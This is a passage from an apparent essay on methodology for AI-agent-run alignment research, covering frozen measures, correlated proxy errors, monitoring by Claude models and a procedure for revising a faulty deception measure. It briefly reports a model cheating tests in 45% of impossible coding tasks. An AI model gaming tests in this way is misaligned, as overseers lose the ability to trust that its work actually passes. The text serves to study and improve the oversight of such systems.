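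This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and its examples from current models are mostly cruder than the behavior it describes. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. The single-benchmark experiments offer more direct support. Chen and colleagues could not easily foresee which benchmark would lead to general improvements, even though jailbreaks are among the best-studied alignment failures and the benchmarks are well known.

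Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of task is safer to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. But people had to judge whether each benchmark was sound, and the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model answers before admitting it. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were faulty, a sample of 25 would contain none of them 28% of the time. Fixing the measure moves human judgment to an earlier stage, where it is easier to inspect, but the result still depends on that judgment.

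Using several proxies helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with the same training will produce studies that share assumptions in this way. Chen and colleagues' checks face the same risk, since Claude models proposed the methods, monitored the agents, and ran and judged the Petri audits.

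Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on problems with known answers, such as research that people finished after the agent's training data ends. To test how well an agent chooses measures, a team could give it the question from one of these finished studies, have it commit to a measure, and check whether that measure would have led to the conclusion that later evidence supported. Until agents do well on such tests, a frozen plan for one of these questions should support only a claim about the named proxy, such as "the model passed this honesty test", and not the broader claim that the model is honest.

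### Revising a bad measure

Freezing a bad measure has a cost. Every further experiment makes the wrong answer more precise, and an agent can run hundreds of experiments before anyone looks. If the team can change the measure whenever it likes, though, it is back to choosing among measures after seeing the results. None of the studies above tested a rule for revision. The following one combines Manheim's advice to schedule reviews with the reasons for freezing a plan in the first place:

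1. Give the revised measure a new version number and keep the old one.
2. Record the fault, the evidence for it and what anyone had seen of the results by then.
3. Rerun every baseline under the new version.
4. Test on fresh data.

If the team looks for faults in the measure only after a disappointing score, it will mostly find those that lowered that method's score. The plan should therefore schedule reviews, for example after every 50 methods. At each review, a person reads answers from the baseline and the leading models without knowing which is which. The agent can report faults at any time, but someone with no stake in the result should decide whether they justify a new version of the measure.

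In the deception experiment, suppose the first version of the measure finds deception in 45% of answers after neutral training and 30% after the new method. A reviewer then notices that the judge passes answers that are literally true but misleading. A corrected version gives 58% and 47%. The method still reduces deception, but by 11 points instead of 15. If the team had rescored only the treated model, it would have compared 47% with the old 45% and concluded that the method increases deception. The team should also rescore the other saved models, because the best method under the old version may not be the best under the new one.

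Fresh data is necessary because the reviewer found the fault by reading answers to the old questions, and the agent has had feedback on those questions. Fresh data protects against luck but not against a revision that favors the method, so the written reasons and the independent decision are just as important. The team should publish the results under both versions of the measure and count the versions it has tried, since each one adds another chance of a false success.

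For small models, all this takes little compute. Ten new training runs as short as those in Chen and colleagues' study would take about five GPU-hours, and rescoring saved models requires no training. A single experiment in Amazon's more compute-intensive system took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, which is a good reason to spend longer on pilots before freezing the measure.

If a review finds a serious fault in the measure, such as a judge that misses a dangerous kind of lie, the team should immediately stop using the score as evidence that the model is safe, even if building a better measure will take another month.
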